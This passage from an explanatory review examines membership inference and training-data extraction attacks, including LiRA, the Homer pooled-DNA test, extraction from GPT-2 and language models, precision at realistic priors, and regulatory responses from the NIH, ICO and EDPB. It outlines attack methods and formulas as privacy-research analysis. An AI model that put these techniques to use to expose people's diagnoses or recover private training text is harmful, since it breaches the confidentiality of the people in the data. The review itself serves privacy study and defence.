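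Their argument for extraction builds on a simpler test. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it, and later ranks all the possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so the chance that it ranks among the first $k$ of $|\mathcal{X}|$ candidates is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. The newspaper can calculate this bound without retraining the model.

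Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as a test of the same kind, in which the real text has to come first among all plausible texts. Each prompt gives the attacker one more chance of a lucky hit. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts tried and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible outputs, then roughly

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

If a model had never trained on a particular random ten-digit number, somebody who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one in ten million chance of getting the model to output it.

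The bound assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely beforehand, and in practice nobody can count them. A model reveals nothing about its training data when it continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" or repeats a string from the prompt. Researchers therefore look for long, unpredictable outputs from short or random prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier extraction studies using this approach reported no false positives.

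Even a convincing extraction shows only that the text was somewhere in the training data, not which document it came from. If hospital A sent a copy of Ana's discharge letter to hospital B, somebody who recovered the letter from their shared model would not know which hospital had trained on it. Ordinary membership tests have more trouble, because they can also react to training text that is merely about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter novels from its training data. It would still have a lower loss on the novels than on copies in which the hero's name is Leo Osborne, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter.

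An attacker who gets a positive result from a membership test learns no content beyond what they supplied, except for anything all the training records have in common, such as an HIV diagnosis. A failed extraction does not show that a record was absent from the training data, since a model may have trained on a passage without being able to reproduce it. Salem and colleagues show that security against membership inference does not in general imply security against reconstruction, in part because their reconstruction attacker knows more to begin with.

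### Whether the same records are at risk

Researchers have often assumed that membership inference and extraction both work because the model has memorised something. If so, the records most exposed to membership inference might also be the easiest to extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, as part of the largest trial of LiRA on language models so far.

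They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to about a billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. For each attack, they drew a fixed dataset, trained every model on a random half of it, and generally used 128 shadow models. In the main experiments, each model went through its data once, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model trained on about 51 million records.

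They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its best score was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and it scored only 0.553 on the largest. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since doubling them from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by 0.2%. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because the training sets overlap in the way that Jälkö and colleagues warn about.

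The attack's decisions about individual records were also unstable. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on models that differed only in the randomness of training, many records switched between "member" and "non-member". Many of the decisions were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

To compare membership inference with extraction, Hayes and colleagues took a model with 140 million parameters and picked the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability for any record was about 0.0067, so an attacker would need about 340 tries for a 90% chance of getting that text at least once. For most of the records, members and non-members alike, the probability was around $10^{-44}$ or lower, which is far too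 low to extract the text by repeated sampling in practice.

One attack can succeed where the other fails because they depend on different quantities. LiRA compares the target model with models trained without the record, whereas extraction needs the record to have a high absolute probability. Suppose that training on a passage raises its probability from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{-44}$. The passage has become a million times as likely, which could be a clear sign of membership, but it is still far too unlikely to be extracted. The reverse happens with a software licence that appears in thousands of documents. The model reproduces the licence, but would do so just as well without any particular copy, so a membership test on that copy finds nothing.

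Another result from the same study fits this explanation. Removing near-duplicates from the training data is a standard recommendation for reducing memorisation, but when Hayes and colleagues did so, LiRA's AUC fell only from 0.683 to 0.680. They removed only 4% of the records, though, and think a stricter clean-up might have more effect.

The two risks do share some causes. Longer passages are more exposed to both attacks, and so are passages used to train larger models on the same amount of data. Carlini and colleagues found this effect of model size for extraction from the GPT-2 family, and Hayes and colleagues found it for LiRA.

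The extraction experiment shows that a record can be exposed to membership inference and still be safe from extraction, which is a narrower conclusion than the "no correlation" that Hayes and colleagues report. They tested only the records that LiRA ranked highest, on one small model after a single pass through its data. Almost none of those records were extractable, so there was little for membership scores to correlate with. Because they did not start from a set of extractable records, the experiment does not show whether such records also tend to have high membership scores.

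Membership inference becomes more effective when a model is trained for longer on less data. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model on about 524,000 records instead of 7 million, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports using strong membership attacks to extract more than half of the training set from fine-tuned language models, which are finished models trained further on a smaller dataset. Hospitals that fine-tune a shared language model on their own notes would be closer to these conditions than to a single pass over millions of web pages.

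## Why being in a training set can be confidential

Any harm from a positive membership test has to come from what the members of the training set have in common. The argument that this harm can be serious has three premises:

1. A sensitive fact determines who is in the training set, so everyone in it shares that fact.
2. The attacker can tie the record to a particular person.
3. The attacker does not already know that the fact is true of that person.

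If all three premises hold, a correct "yes" discloses the fact. The HIV data from Latin America and the Caribbean satisfies the first premise, because every patient in it had HIV. The second often holds, because the attacker already has the record and may well know whose it is. For example, an insurer that paid for a patient's tests might have the same results as the hospital, with her name on them.

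The third premise is hard to satisfy because the best attacks need the complete record, which may already contain the sensitive fact. A complete record from an HIV clinic would probably list antiretroviral drugs, so anyone who held it would know the diagnosis before running the test. The argument works best for records that are detailed enough to test and belong to a known person, but don't contain the sensitive fact. A chest scan may qualify, but a genome is a better example, and the earliest membership attack used genomes.

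### Pooled DNA

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) started from the forensic problem of telling whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture of many people's DNA. Such a mixture might come from a surface that dozens of people had touched.

Their method uses single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Most SNPs come in two variants, A and B, and everyone has two copies of each position. A person's frequency of A at SNP $j$, written $Y_j$, is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1. The mixture has its own frequency, $M_j$, and so does a reference population of similar ancestry, $\mathrm{Pop}_j$. For each SNP, Homer and colleagues compute

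$$D_j = |Y_j - \mathrm{Pop}_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. They then average over all $s$ SNPs and compare the average with its expected noise:

$$T = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

For someone who is not in the mixture, $T$ should be near zero. For a contributor it should be well above zero.

Suppose allele A has a frequency of 0.30 in the population, and a woman with two copies of it joins 99 other people in a mixture. The expected frequency in the mixture rises from 0.30 to 0.307. Nobody could detect this at one SNP, because the frequency in a random group of 100 people varies by about 0.03. But she pulls the mixture towards her own genotype at every SNP, by about 0.003 on average if all of them have this frequency. Over 50,000 independent SNPs, the noise in the average falls to about 0.00014,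 so her contribution is about 20 times the noise. Neighbouring SNPs are not independent, so the true ratio is smaller.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on real DNA by mixing equal amounts from 41 or 47 people and diluting some of these mixtures with DNA from 184 others. In all of these mixtures, they identified every contributor they tested for and wrongly flagged nobody, even when each of those contributors supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. The test separated contributors from non-contributors just as well with 50,000 SNPs as with about 500,000. In mixtures of only two people, it also flagged contributors' close relatives, so an attacker might be able to use a parent's genome instead of the target's.

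The same arithmetic applies to published research. A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls) and often reports how common each genetic variant is in each group. Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's genome could use these frequencies to test whether that person was in the study. Researchers had assumed that pooling the data concealed who took part.

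This attack satisfies all three premises. The disease defines the group of cases, a genome identifies its owner almost uniquely, and for most diseases the genome doesn't reveal whether the owner is ill. The attack also avoids the earlier difficulty with Ana's scans, where the attacker's scan differed from the ones in the training data, because any sample of her DNA gives practically the same genome.

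### How the NIH responded

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran public databases of results from such studies. It removed the pooled files on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared, according to a background document (NIH, 2008). NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) explained that anyone with a person's detailed genetic data could use the public frequencies to infer whether that person was a case or a control. The agency thought it unlikely that people outside research would have such data, but expected access to grow. From then on, scientists who wanted the pooled results had to apply to a committee.

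Ten years later the NIH reopened access to the results of most studies. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018), the announcement co-written by the director of the NIH's genome institute, reported that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, apart from researchers showing that it could happen. Journals and other databases had gone on publishing summary results throughout the decade, so attackers had plenty of opportunity. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the attack was rare, but not that it never happened, because a test on downloaded data leaves no trace and its victim would have no reason to suspect one.

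The NIH kept an exception for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits, where a finding of membership would reveal more or be easier to tie to a person. According to NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource*, the institution that submits a study decides whether open access is appropriate. In December 2025, NIH suggested that future guidance might list genomic summary results among the data that typically need no access controls (NIH, 2025). Under the same proposal, "potentially stigmatizing traits" would still be a reason to consider controls.

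NIH has been stricter about generative models than about summary statistics. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model as a derivative of the controlled genomic data it was trained on. Until NIH issued further guidance, researchers could share the model's parameters only with collaborators who had approved access to the data, and had to give up the model when the project closed. Federated learning consists largely of exchanging parameters, so a federation that trained such a model would seem to need approval for everyone who received them.

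### What regulators call it

Official bodies in the United States and Europe all treat membership inference as a privacy matter, but they mean different things by it. The American standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it as a privacy attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, alongside data reconstruction, and credits Homer and colleagues with introducing it. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and doesn't rank them by severity, but NIST does call membership inference a great concern when organisations release aggregate information or models trained on user data. It adds that membership has privacy implications by itself "in certain situations", such as in a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

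Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital. A successful attack would show that a patient had visited one of the contributing hospitals while the data was being collected, but would not reveal anything from the patient's record. The ICO considers the risk lower if the training data comes from a large number of people in the general population, but warns of a serious privacy risk if it comes from patients with dementia or HIV. The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of an audit toolkit, lists protection against membership inference among the security measures an organisation should have.

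A different issue under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is whether a trained model is itself personal data. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its Recital 26 exempts anonymous information, from which nobody could identify a person by any of "the means reasonably likely to be used". In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, how this applies to models trained on personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) told national authorities to decide case by case.

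According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* adds that the assessment of extraction must consider membership inference. A hospital whose model is vulnerable to membership inference would therefore have trouble calling it anonymous.

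That finding concerns whether people can be identified, not whether this would harm them. A supermarket's model could fail the test as easily as an HIV clinic's. The EDPB's opinion also does not cover the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data, including health data.

Researchers disagree about what "reasonably likely" implies. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, argue that counting the members an attack can identify with confidence fits the legal standard. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that Recital 26 also takes cost, time and available technology into account. They consider an attack disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target model, which would rule out most attacks that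 use shadow models. That conclusion seems too hasty for small models. All the shadow models for Carlini and colleagues' small image classifier would take about a day to train, and those for a diagnostic model built on a few thousand patient records may well take less time.

### The membership paradox

Jebreel and colleagues also have a more fundamental objection, which they call the membership paradox. They argue that the attacker would gain little even if the attack required no resources. If the training data covers only part of a population, anyone the attack exposes can plausibly deny being in it. If the data covers the whole population, everyone already knows who is in it.

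Their reasoning is easiest to see in the case of an attacker who wants to fill in a missing fact. Suppose a bank trains a model on half the adults in a town. An attacker who knows Ana's age, sex and street wants to know her salary, so they make up a record with those details and a salary of €40,000, and correctly infer that it was in the training set. If four women in the town fit the description, the record could belong to any of them, and Ana can say that it isn't hers. If the bank had used every adult's record and Ana were the only match, the salary would have to be hers, but her membership would not have been secret because every adult was included.

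Jebreel and colleagues add two more conditions. First, no two records must match what the attacker knows but differ in the confidential value, because the attacker could not then tell which was Ana's. Second, the attacker must not start with implausibly detailed knowledge. They found that none of the datasets used to test 13 influential attacks covered a whole population, and they conclude that none of those attacks could establish a confidential attribute beyond doubt.

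This is a good argument when the attacker knows only a few common details, but it is weaker when membership itself is the sensitive fact. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and mention mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes. They describe these as training sets in which every member shares a single confidential value. This already meets one of their conditions, because the records cannot differ in that value.

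In the bank example, Ana's denial is plausible only if the record could be someone else's. If the attacker tests her genome, nobody else in the town matches it, unless she has an identical twin. A study that recruits one HIV patient in a hundred exposes fewer people than a study of all of them, but a correct "yes" reveals just as much about each person it exposes. Whether denial is plausible depends on how distinctive the record is. A high-resolution scan is probably close to unique, but a row with an age, a sex and two rounded blood values may fit several people, who can still deny that it is theirs.

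The other half of the paradox depends on which population the data covers. Jebreel and colleagues use the example of a national census, where anyone can assume that a given resident is included. A register of every HIV patient in the country would be just as complete, but an outsider doesn't know who belongs on it. Membership is trivial only if the attacker already knows that the person belongs to the population, which is the case where the third premise fails. Completeness can even make the attack more revealing, because an attacker who reliably learns that someone is not in a complete register would also learn that the person has no HIV diagnosis, while absence from a partial study leaves that open.

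Ana can still deny the result by saying that the attack made a mistake. Jebreel and colleagues would count an attack as a threat only if at least 95% of the people it flags are members. How often real attacks reach that level depends heavily on the prior, but it is unclear why harm should require so much certainty. At one point Jebreel and colleagues ask only that an attack significantly shift what the attacker believes, and they grant that less certain results may provide leads for further investigation. A court would want something close to proof, but an employer can turn down an applicant on a suspicion, and the applicant may never find out why.

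Jebreel and colleagues recommend changing the training data rather than adding noise to the model, for instance by training on a random sample of the population. In the HIV study, this would protect the patients left out of the sample but do little for those in it. They also suggest ensuring that confidential values vary among similar records. That would help, because if the hospitals added patients without HIV, membership would no longer imply the diagnosis. The attacker would have to infer HIV status separately, and the paradox would largely apply again.

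### Four training sets

A consortium of hospitals that trains a model only on patients with one rare disease is close to the worst case. The disease determines who is included, and unusual patients tend to have unusual records, which are easier to link to a person and easier to detect. The third premise is the most likely to fail, because some rare diseases are visible and some patients campaign publicly for research into theirs. The first premise fails if the consortium also trains on healthy volunteers, as many diagnostic projects must. The attacker then has to work out which group the person was in, as Homer's method does when a study publishes separate frequencies for cases and controls.

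Knowing that someone's phone is one of the millions that train a keyboard model reveals little more than which keyboard they use. The training records are more sensitive because they contain whatever people have typed. But an attacker who tests whether a sentence is in the training set already has the sentence, and a positive result shows only that somebody typed it. The result becomes harmful when the attacker can link the sentence to a particular phone. For example, an employer trying to find out who leaked a memo would want to know which employee had typed its opening line, and a record-level attack alone wouldn't show that.

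CIFAR-10, the image collection behind many of the results reported so far, does not satisfy the first two premises. Learning that a photograph of a truck was in the training set reveals nothing about anyone. Jebreel and colleagues point out that most of the datasets in the attacks they reviewed contain public, non-sensitive data, which makes the experiments easy to repeat. Those experiments measure how well an attack works but not how much harm it does. With public photographs, the developer is sometimes the one who wants to keep membership secret, since they may not have had permission to use them.

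In a census, the prior probability of membership is close to 100%, so by the entropy formula in the previous section even a perfect membership test conveys almost nothing. People's answers are still confidential. The US Census Bureau studied how far an attacker could reconstruct them from published data, and NIST reports that this work led the Bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Membership inference hardly matters for a census, where the threat is reconstruction, but for the HIV register a membership test alone is enough to expose a diagnosis.

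### What the client adds

In the ICO's example, the attacker learns only that the person visited "one of the hospitals", whereas a source-level attack on a federation can reveal which hospital. If all the clients are general hospitals, this mostly adds the person's rough location, which matters to someone hiding from a violent partner but is usually less sensitive than a diagnosis.

Learning which client held a record reveals much more if the clients differ in what they treat. Suppose that fifty sites with equal numbers of patients train a model to predict how long people stay in hospital, and one of them is an addiction clinic. The first premise holds for the clinic but not for the federation, because no sensitive fact defines the training set as a whole. If an attacker learns only that Ana's record was in the training data, and has no other clue, the chance that it came from the clinic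 is 2%. If the attacker also learns, correctly, that the clinic was the source, they know that she was a patient there. This second step adds $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, measured as in the previous section, and causes all of the harm.

A risk assessment of only the combined data would miss this. The federation could accurately describe its training set as a broad sample of hospital patients, which the ICO considers less risky, while the clinic's patients faced the kind of risk the ICO calls serious. The clinic's dataset is also likely to be smaller than a general hospital's, and small clients' models tend to overfit.

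The time of treatment can leak in a similar way. If a site contributed data only from 2021, identifying it as the source of a patient's record also reveals the year of the visit. Someone who knew that Ana took three months' unexplained leave that year could connect the leave to her treatment.

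## How sure an attacker can be that a record was used

A positive membership test discloses a diagnosis only if the attacker can trust the result. That trust depends on precision, the share of flagged records that are members. An attack that rarely flags non-members can still have poor precision, because non-members may outnumber members a thousand to one.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose an HIV clinic in a city of 400,000 people trains a model on all of its 400 patients, and an attacker tests a record for every resident, so the prior is 0.1%. If the attack works as well as Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) did on CIFAR-10 photographs, it will have a true-positive rate of 2.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. It would then flag about 8.8 of the 400 patients and 4.0 of the 399,600 other residents, for a precision of 8.8/12.8, or 69%.

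For any prior $p$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

When the attack flags a record, the odds that the record is a member are multiplied by TPR/FPR, which here is 2,200. In the city, odds of 1 to 999 become about 2.2 to 1. The table shows LiRA's precision on CIFAR-10 at two thresholds.

| Prior | Strict threshold (TPR 2.2%, FPR 0.001%) | Looser threshold (TPR 8.4%, FPR 0.1%) |
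|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.95% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 95.7% | 45.9% |
| 0.1% | 68.8% | 7.8% |

The looser threshold catches almost four times as many members, but at a prior of 1%, most of the records it flags are not members. For a single record, LiRA's score replaces the ratio. Ana's score of 19 in the earlier example would raise a 1% prior to only 16%.

The usual membership game sets the prior at 50%, where both thresholds look excellent. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that the prior is usually far lower when membership carries a real risk. In their example of an epidemic, the members are the patients a hospital has admitted and the non-members are everyone else in the city. With ten non-members for every member, the attack they built for such conditions reached a best precision of 97.5% on shopping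 histories and 93% on news articles. But both target models had overfitted badly, classifying every training record correctly but only 71% and 84% of new ones.

The less likely an attacker initially thinks it is that a record was used, the more a "yes" from the attack reveals, but the harder it is to believe. To be 95% sure, an attacker who starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 171, and one who starts at 1% needs 1,881.

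### Better training and borrowed thresholds

LiRA's ratio of 2,200 comes from an experiment that favoured the attacker. The test had 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of them is a quarter of one image, so the researcher sets the threshold just high enough that no non-member passes, which a real attacker cannot do.

Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models and treated each in turn as the target, setting its threshold using only the other 255 as shadow models. For each shadow model, they calculated the threshold that would have given the desired false-positive rate, then used the median. The table gives the results for the three CIFAR-10 training recipes described earlier, with a target false-positive rate of 0.001%. The stronger precautions are distorting the training images in more ways, pasting patches of one image into another, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

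| Training | Accuracy on new images | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision at 10% prior | Precision at 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger precautions | 94.1% | 0.22% | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Precautions and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.08% | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The attacker loses almost nothing by using the borrowed threshold against the standard model. The attack finds far fewer members when it targets the better-trained models, and the threshold transfers badly to them.

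The precision columns are averages over the 256 targets, so they cannot be calculated from the average rates beside them. On a few targets the borrowed threshold failed completely, which pushed up the mean false-positive rate. The figures for a 1% prior are also very coarse. LiRA flagged about 21 members of a typical pretrained model, so its measured precision was 100% if it flagged no non-members and about 18% if it flagged one. The average of 49% therefore mixes targets with no false alarms and targets with one or more, and an attacker cannot tell which kind they are facing.

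A careful attacker could also do better than the table shows. When Jebreel and Sánchez used one variance for all records instead of one per record, the attack on the model with stronger precautions found 0.64% of members, with 96.7% precision at a 10% prior and 80% at a 1% prior.

They conclude that good training protects privacy without reducing accuracy. That holds for CIFAR-10, but the precautions alone lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on shopping histories. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues had found that their more accurate CIFAR-10 models tended to be more vulnerable. Those models differed in size and design as well as training, and larger models leaked more.

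### Flags that change from run to run

Jebreel and Sánchez also ran the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed, and compared the images that the attack flagged. On average, half of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, 367 (7.6%) were flagged in all 12. When the training recipe and the type of model varied too, the share flagged in every run fell to 2.5%.

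The scores behind the flags varied less between repeats than the flags did. The images ranked similarly by vulnerability in each repeat, with a correlation of about 0.83. Of the images that made the top 1% in one repeat but missed it in another, about 90% still came in the top 6% there, so most of the disagreement was among images close to the threshold.

This instability is a problem for a hospital that wants to find and protect its most exposed patients, because a single audit would miss many of them. It also offers little reassurance to patients whose records are in a model already released, because the attacker faces that one fixed model. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that variation between runs does not make such a model safe.

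An attacker can also repeat the attack and keep only the flags that recur. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), this raised the precision of LiRA and some other attacks above 95%, with most of the gain in the first six repeats. If half of the tested records were members, as is usual, 95% precision means that the attack flagged members at 19 times the rate of non-members. With the same ratio and a prior of 1%, about five in six flags would still be wrong.

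### Records that resemble members

The false-positive rate in the formula is an average over all non-members. For a non-member that closely resembles a member, the rate can be much higher.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a court case in which an investigator uses a membership attack to show that a company trained a model on private data. The company defends itself by finding images that the model was not trained on but represents internally in almost the same way as the images the attack flagged. It then asks the court to run the attack on the images it found.

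Rezaei and Liu tried this defence on two CIFAR-10 models, using look-alikes from a larger public collection. LiRA's lowest achievable false-positive rates on ordinary non-members were 0.034% and 0.011%, and both rose to about 1.1% on the look-alikes. Another attack's rate rose more than 1,800-fold. Both models had overfitted heavily, so the exact figures may not apply to better models. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks detect groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which one the model trained on.

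They compare this with tests of firearms examiners, who match bullets to guns. Examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time when the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% of the time when it could be missing. Membership experiments resemble the easier test, since they normally include all the true members.

The effect is far larger for language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set LiRA's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, using models trained on no version of the article. When the training data contained another version but not the article itself, LiRA wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia text, the rate rose from 1.4%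 to 81%. For articles with no other version, the rate stayed close to the intended one.

A modest number of near-duplicates is enough to spoil the average. If 5% of non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data, the overall false-positive rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 99.7\% \approx 5.9\%$$

which is almost six times the rate the attacker was aiming for. Removing close duplicates before training did not solve the problem, because looser ones survived the filter and still triggered the attack more than 90% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. Paraphrases in different words triggered it only 10% of the time, so the attack reacts mostly to shared wording.

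Near-duplicates affect classifiers and language models differently. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues put eight altered copies of an image into the training data and then tested for the original. For the most vulnerable images, the attack's advantage fell from 0.55 to 0.11, because the model had already learned from the copies nearly everything it would have learned from the original. A language model still responded to the exact text, so an attacker who knew that near-duplicates were present could recognise a true member. An attacker who doesn't know this will see a high score whether the record itself was used or only near-duplicates of it.

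An attack can wrongly flag a record as training data because the model was trained on a similar one. How much this error protects the patient depends on whose record the similar one is. For example, an attacker might test this year's letter about Ana. If the hospital trained on last year's letter about her, which has mostly the same text, the attacker is wrong about which letter was used but still learns that Ana's data was used. If the hospital trained instead on another patient's letter that follows the same template, the attacker wrongly concludes that Ana's data was used.

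### Four tests of a threat

Jebreel and colleagues' membership paradox concerns what a correct answer would reveal. They also examined whether attackers can get correct answers under realistic conditions. They reviewed 13 influential black-box attacks on classifiers, which earlier papers had tried on various datasets in 61 combinations, and applied four tests.

| Test | Pass mark | Passed |
|---|---|---|
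| The model is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| The model is competitive | Accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | Finds some members at a false-positive rate near zero, with at least 95% precision at a 10% prior | 16 of 61 pairs |
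| The cost is feasible | At most one extra model to train, and no expensive decision rule | 5 of 13 attacks |

Jebreel and colleagues could assess 37 pairs for overfitting, and only 7 of those used a model that was both well generalised and competitive. All seven involved easy tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying cancer cells or reading handwritten digits. No pair passed all four tests, and they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice.

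The review shows that nobody had demonstrated an attack under all four conditions. It doesn't show that attacks fail under them. An attack that its inventors tried only on an overfitted model doesn't meet the first condition, even if it would have worked on a better model, and a pair with missing figures cannot pass. The re-evaluation of LiRA is better evidence because Jebreel and Sánchez attacked well-trained models.

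Some of the pass marks are also questionable, and the one for overfitting is too lenient. The standard CIFAR-10 model passes easily, even though its loss is 71 times higher on new images than on training images. Carlini and colleagues found that models with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ 100-fold in vulnerability. The ratio of test loss to training loss would be a better measure, since LiRA's success rose steadily with it across the 41 configurations that Jebreel and Sánchez tried.

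The accuracy threshold for calling a model competitive seems too strict for some datasets and meaningless for others. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a model needs about 94.5% to pass. The model that Jebreel and Sánchez trained with stronger precautions reached 94.1% and would narrowly fail. Yet it passes the test for overfitting, and LiRA with a shared variance reached the required precision against it. Carlini and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models that others had trained and published, and identified about 5% of one model's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the Texas hospital records, the review's best published accuracy is 57%, achieved by the model that Shokri and colleagues attacked, so that model could not fail. The count of 12 is also slightly generous. It matches a margin of five percentage points, but the stated rule, 5% of the best accuracy,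 would leave nine.

The reliability test is lenient towards attacks that made no false alarms in their original experiment, because it counts them as reliable at any prior. As the results with borrowed thresholds showed, an attack that makes no false alarms on one set of non-members may make some when its threshold is chosen realistically.

The computing test ignores the size of the model. One attack on handwritten digits passed the other three tests and failed this one because it needed 50 extra models, which is not much computing for a digit classifier. However, the attack identified only one member.

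### When a few people are enough

Carlini and colleagues consider an attack successful if it reliably identifies even a few members of a sensitive dataset, however many it misses. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) likewise treats precision as the right measure and the share of members found as irrelevant. By this standard, a true-positive rate of 0.08% is not reassuring, because it means the attack identifies about 20 of 25,000 patients.

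This seems right as a standard of harm, but it applies only if the attacker can trust the flags on those 20 people. The re-evaluation gives some reason to trust them. In all 12 repeats, LiRA flagged the same 90 of the 50,000 images for at least one of the 128 models trained on them and for none of the 128 that were not. A small group of records therefore seems exposed whenever the model is retrained. But no image was flagged in every repeat for at least half of the models trained on it, so LiRA often missed even the most exposed records.

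Small datasets are likely to contain more such records. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers that start from a pretrained model, as many medical ones do. In a simplified version of such a classifier, they prove that for large enough classes

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{S}}$$

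where $S$ is the number of training examples per class and $c$ depends on the record and on the chosen false-positive rate. A hospital with a quarter of the patients would leak twice as much by this measure. The site in Haiti has 35 times as many patients as the smaller Honduran site in the HIV data, so if the rule held there and the classes were similarly balanced, the Honduran site's local model would give an attacker about six times the advantage. Experiments on real image datasets showed the same kind of decline. For the single most vulnerable records the decline was slower, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting them adequately would take an extremely large dataset.

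The review's tests are therefore poorly suited to a federation of specialist clinics. A model trained on a few hundred patients may overfit despite every precaution and still be the best one available, so doctors would use it. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves warn that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the gap in loss that LiRA exploits. For a rare disease, there may be no published result to compare the model with. Training shadow models on so few records would also take little compute.

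The reliability test carries over best, though few attackers will have a prior of 10%. A doctor who referred Ana to the HIV clinic could start from a much higher prior, but already knows her diagnosis. An employer who picks her at random from the city's population starts at 0.1%. At that prior, a flag has almost a one in three chance of being wrong, even with LiRA's best ratio. Ana has most reason to fear an attacker who already suspects something. If her employer has noticed her regular absences and puts the chance that her record was used at 20%, a ratio of 84, which LiRA reached at its looser threshold, would raise that chance to 95%.

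## How membership tests help to recover training data

The second argument for concern is that membership tests help attackers recover training data from models offered as a service. A test needs a candidate record to check, but an attacker who can generate many guesses at a record can use the test to pick out the right one.

### Two kinds of extraction

A company that sells access to a model has to guard against both training-data extraction and model stealing, which is also called extraction. Bai and colleagues give model stealing as an example of a more advanced attack that membership inference can strengthen. In MExMI, one such method, the thief has a large pool of inputs without answers, sends some of them to the service and trains a copy on the replies. Queries cost money, so the thief uses a membership test to find inputs that the original model probably trained on, which should be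 the most useful for training the copy. Salem and colleagues point out that model stealing can in turn help attacks on the training data, because the thief then has white-box access.

### Generating text and testing it

An attacker can extract training data from a language model by generating a large amount of text with it and then using a membership test to decide which passages come from the training data. Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2 this way.

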